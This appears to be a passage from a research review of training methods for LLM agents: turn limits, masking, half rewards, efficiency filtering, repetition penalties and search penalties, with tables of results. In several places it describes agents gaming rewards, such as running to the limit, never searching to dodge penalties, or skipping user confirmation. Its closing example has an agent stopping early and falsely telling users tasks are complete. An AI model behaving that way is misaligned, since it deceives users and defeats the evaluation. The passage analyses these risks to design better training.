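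Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same masking in *SWE-Master* and got the opposite result. They first trained a coding model of similar size to imitate successful episodes, then applied reinforcement learning. With masking, the reward fell steadily until training collapsed. They suggest the difference comes from their starting model, which had already learned from long episodes, and from their harder mix of tasks. Together AI used reinforcement learning from the start, on simpler tasks.

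Giving zero reward to episodes that reached a limit hadn't worked either. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20 per cent of episodes did so, often because the agent kept writing and changing tests without submitting. The researchers graded the unsubmitted work and found that 24.3 per cent of these episodes had already fixed the fault, so in about 5 per cent of all early episodes the agent got no reward for a correct fix. They blame the failure to submit on a lack of confidence and on the agent's own tests, which were sometimes stricter than the task required.

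To solve this, they automatically submitted the agent's work at the 150-turn limit and gave it half the usual reward if it was correct. Training became stable, and success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent. But the average number of turns also rose, from 94 to 111, and many of the trained agent's episodes lasted between 120 and 140 turns, close to the limit.

The half reward may have contributed to this increase. In the table, it slightly reinforces an episode that never finished, because the group mean is below 0.5. The average training reward also started below that, at 0.35. On easier tasks, where most attempts succeed, the half reward would discourage running to the limit. Song and colleagues also told the agent after every turn how many turns remained. In the broken-search experiment, smaller models that knew their budget often waited until the end of it.

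Longer episodes may also have helped the agent succeed. When the researchers raised the limit from 25 to 150 turns, success increased until the limit reached about 125. GRPO's division by length can't explain the growth in either project, because both divided by a constant instead. Song and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent submitted too early.

Golubev and colleagues raise another objection to masking. In their training, episodes often ran too long because the agent was repeating itself. Masking these episodes removes the examples that would teach the agent not to loop, so looping can become more common. *What Broke & Why* describes the opposite case, in which many good attempts were too long for the limit. Masking discarded most of the training data and the reward stopped improving, and raising the limit solved the problem.

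These reports suggest that developers should find out why episodes reach the limit before deciding how to treat them. Masking is reasonable for episodes that fail through no fault of the agent, such as when its test environment doesn't start, but it is a poor choice for loops because the agent needs to learn to avoid them.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses a compromise (third row of the table). It leaves the actions in a cut-off episode out of the update but still counts the episode's reward in the group mean. If that reward is low, the mean falls, and training reinforces successful episodes more strongly. Training still doesn't directly discourage the actions that used up the agent's budget.

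### Choosing which episodes to imitate

Developers who train an agent on recorded episodes can leave out the slow ones. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fara-1.5*, a family of models that operate web browsers. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, attempted the training tasks. A language model then checked each episode for loops and unnecessary actions and rated its efficiency from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded episodes that scored below 4, even if the result was correct.

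A filter like this could favour agents that skip important steps. For example, an agent can book a flight faster if it doesn't ask the user to confirm. The researchers therefore added checks for correctness and for whether the agent had stopped to ask the user when it should have.

Awadallah and colleagues don't report results without the efficiency filter, so its effect on success or task length is unknown. Their 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 63.4 per cent of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on popular websites, compared with 34.1 per cent for their previous 7-billion-parameter model. But they also changed the training data, the underlying model and the model that produced the examples. Larger models in the family took fewer steps on average, but the filter doesn't explain that difference because they all learned from the same data.

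There is better evidence that imitating successful episodes can make an agent faster, even without an efficiency rating. As Song and colleagues increased the number of successful training episodes from zero to about 60,000, their model's success rate rose from 6.2 to 57.8 per cent and its average number of turns fell from about 115 to 94. They had excluded episodes longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens from the training data, mainly to save memory.

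Later, the researchers gave the reinforcement-trained model a tool for finding where code is defined and used, then trained it on successful examples that used the tool. The average number of turns fell from 111 to 92, while the success rate barely changed, from 61.4 to 61.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the reduction in turns partly to the tool and partly to the extra training.

If long episodes are removed, an agent sees only short successes and may not learn to persist on hard tasks, which often need more steps. Rating the needless steps in an episode, as Awadallah and colleagues do, is fairer than setting a single limit on length.

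*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) filters in the other direction, excluding successful episodes that are too short because it is hard to tell whether the agent's actions earned the reward. For instance, an episode in which the agent guesses correctly after one search would be a poor example of how to answer harder questions.

### Penalising repetition

A penalty for repeated steps lets an agent keep working as long as it finds something new. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on ALFWorld's household tasks in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They deducted one-fortieth of the reward for success each time the environment returned text that had already appeared in the episode. Failed commands always return "Nothing happens", so the agent was penalized for every failed command after the first in an episode.

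The researchers trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with the penalty and one without, and kept all other settings the same. In one task, both copies picked up a mug they had to cool. The copy trained without the penalty then kept trying to go to where it already was until it ran out of steps. The other went to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

| Measure | Familiar homes, no penalty | Familiar homes, penalty | New homes, no penalty | New homes, penalty |
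|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 39.1 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 52.3 |
| Average steps per episode | 37.9 | 31.0 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| Steps that returned repeated text (%) | 59.3 | 37.0 | 61.8 | 36.6 |

Most of the reduction in length came from completing more tasks. These episodes end automatically when the agent succeeds and otherwise run for the full 50 steps. Based on the success rates, successful episodes in familiar homes averaged an estimated 19 steps without the penalty and 17 with it. The result comes from a single training run per setting, stopped after 100 updates.

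These tasks end automatically when the agent succeeds, so it never has to decide whether its work is complete. Dupty and colleagues therefore couldn't measure whether agents stopped too early, and agents that must choose a finish action may respond differently to the training changes.

Matching the exact text is simple but limited. A coding agent that reruns its tests after a new edit may be penalized for getting the same "all tests passed" message as before, even though the check was useful. An agent with a broken search tool could get a different irrelevant paragraph each time and always avoid the penalty.

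*Long-MDR* uses a related penalty for repeated searches, which applies even when the final answer is correct.

*BranPO* (2026) takes a milder approach and masks redundant steps instead of penalising them, so training doesn't reinforce a useless search just because the episode succeeded. When the researchers removed this masking and allowed up to eight interactions per question, the number of searches rose rapidly and training became less stable.

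### Teaching a search agent when to answer

*SAAS*, a method for training search agents, penalises searches that the agent doesn't need, either because it already knows the answer or because it has already found enough evidence. The method updates the point at which searches count as unnecessary during training, since the agent may stop needing some searches as it improves.

A fixed penalty can't separate needed searches from unnecessary ones. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, an agent loses the same amount whether or not it could have answered without searching. SAAS also trains the agent in stages, because it could otherwise avoid penalties by never searching, much as the model in *S1-VL* learned never to call a tool.

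The method is meant to reduce searching without lowering accuracy. Measuring accuracy would catch many harmful early stops but not all of them, because an agent that stops searching and guesses correctly scores the same as one that stopped when it knew the answer.

### What the studies measured

The table compares the remedies that have results on success or length. In several rows, other parts of the training changed too, so the figures don't show the effect of the remedy alone.

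| Remedy | Source | Success | Length | Early stops | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for steps above a threshold | Golubev and colleagues | Rose from 20.5 to 39.0% | Steps rose in the second stage | Not measured | Giving up on hard tasks |
| Discount on correct episodes | Moonshot AI | Rose from 8.6 to 26.9% | Averaged 23 steps, with no comparison | Not measured | Guessing early |
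| Discount on reasoning tokens | Ayoub and colleagues | Changed by −1.2 to +10 points | Fell by 13 to 43% | Not measured separately | Answering before reasoning enough |
| Masking cut-off episodes | Together AI | Rose from 23 to 42% | Text per step fell, steps rose | Not measured | Losing examples of loops |
| Half reward for correct work at the limit | Song and colleagues | Rose from 57.8 to 61.4% | Rose from 94 to 111 turns | Not measured | Running to the limit |
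| Removing inefficient examples | Awadallah and colleagues | No comparison | No comparison | Not measured | Skipping useful steps |
| Penalty for repeated observations | Dupty and colleagues | Rose from 39.1 to 57.8% | Fell from 37.9 to 31.0 steps | Not possible in these tasks | Avoiding useful re-checks |

None of these studies measured success, length and early stops together. Success and length can both look good while early stopping gets worse. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and runs out of steps on the other 40. After training with a step penalty, it still solves 60 and runs out of steps on 25, but it stops early on the other 15 and wrongly tells the user they are complete. Its success rate hasn't changed, and its average episode is shorter.
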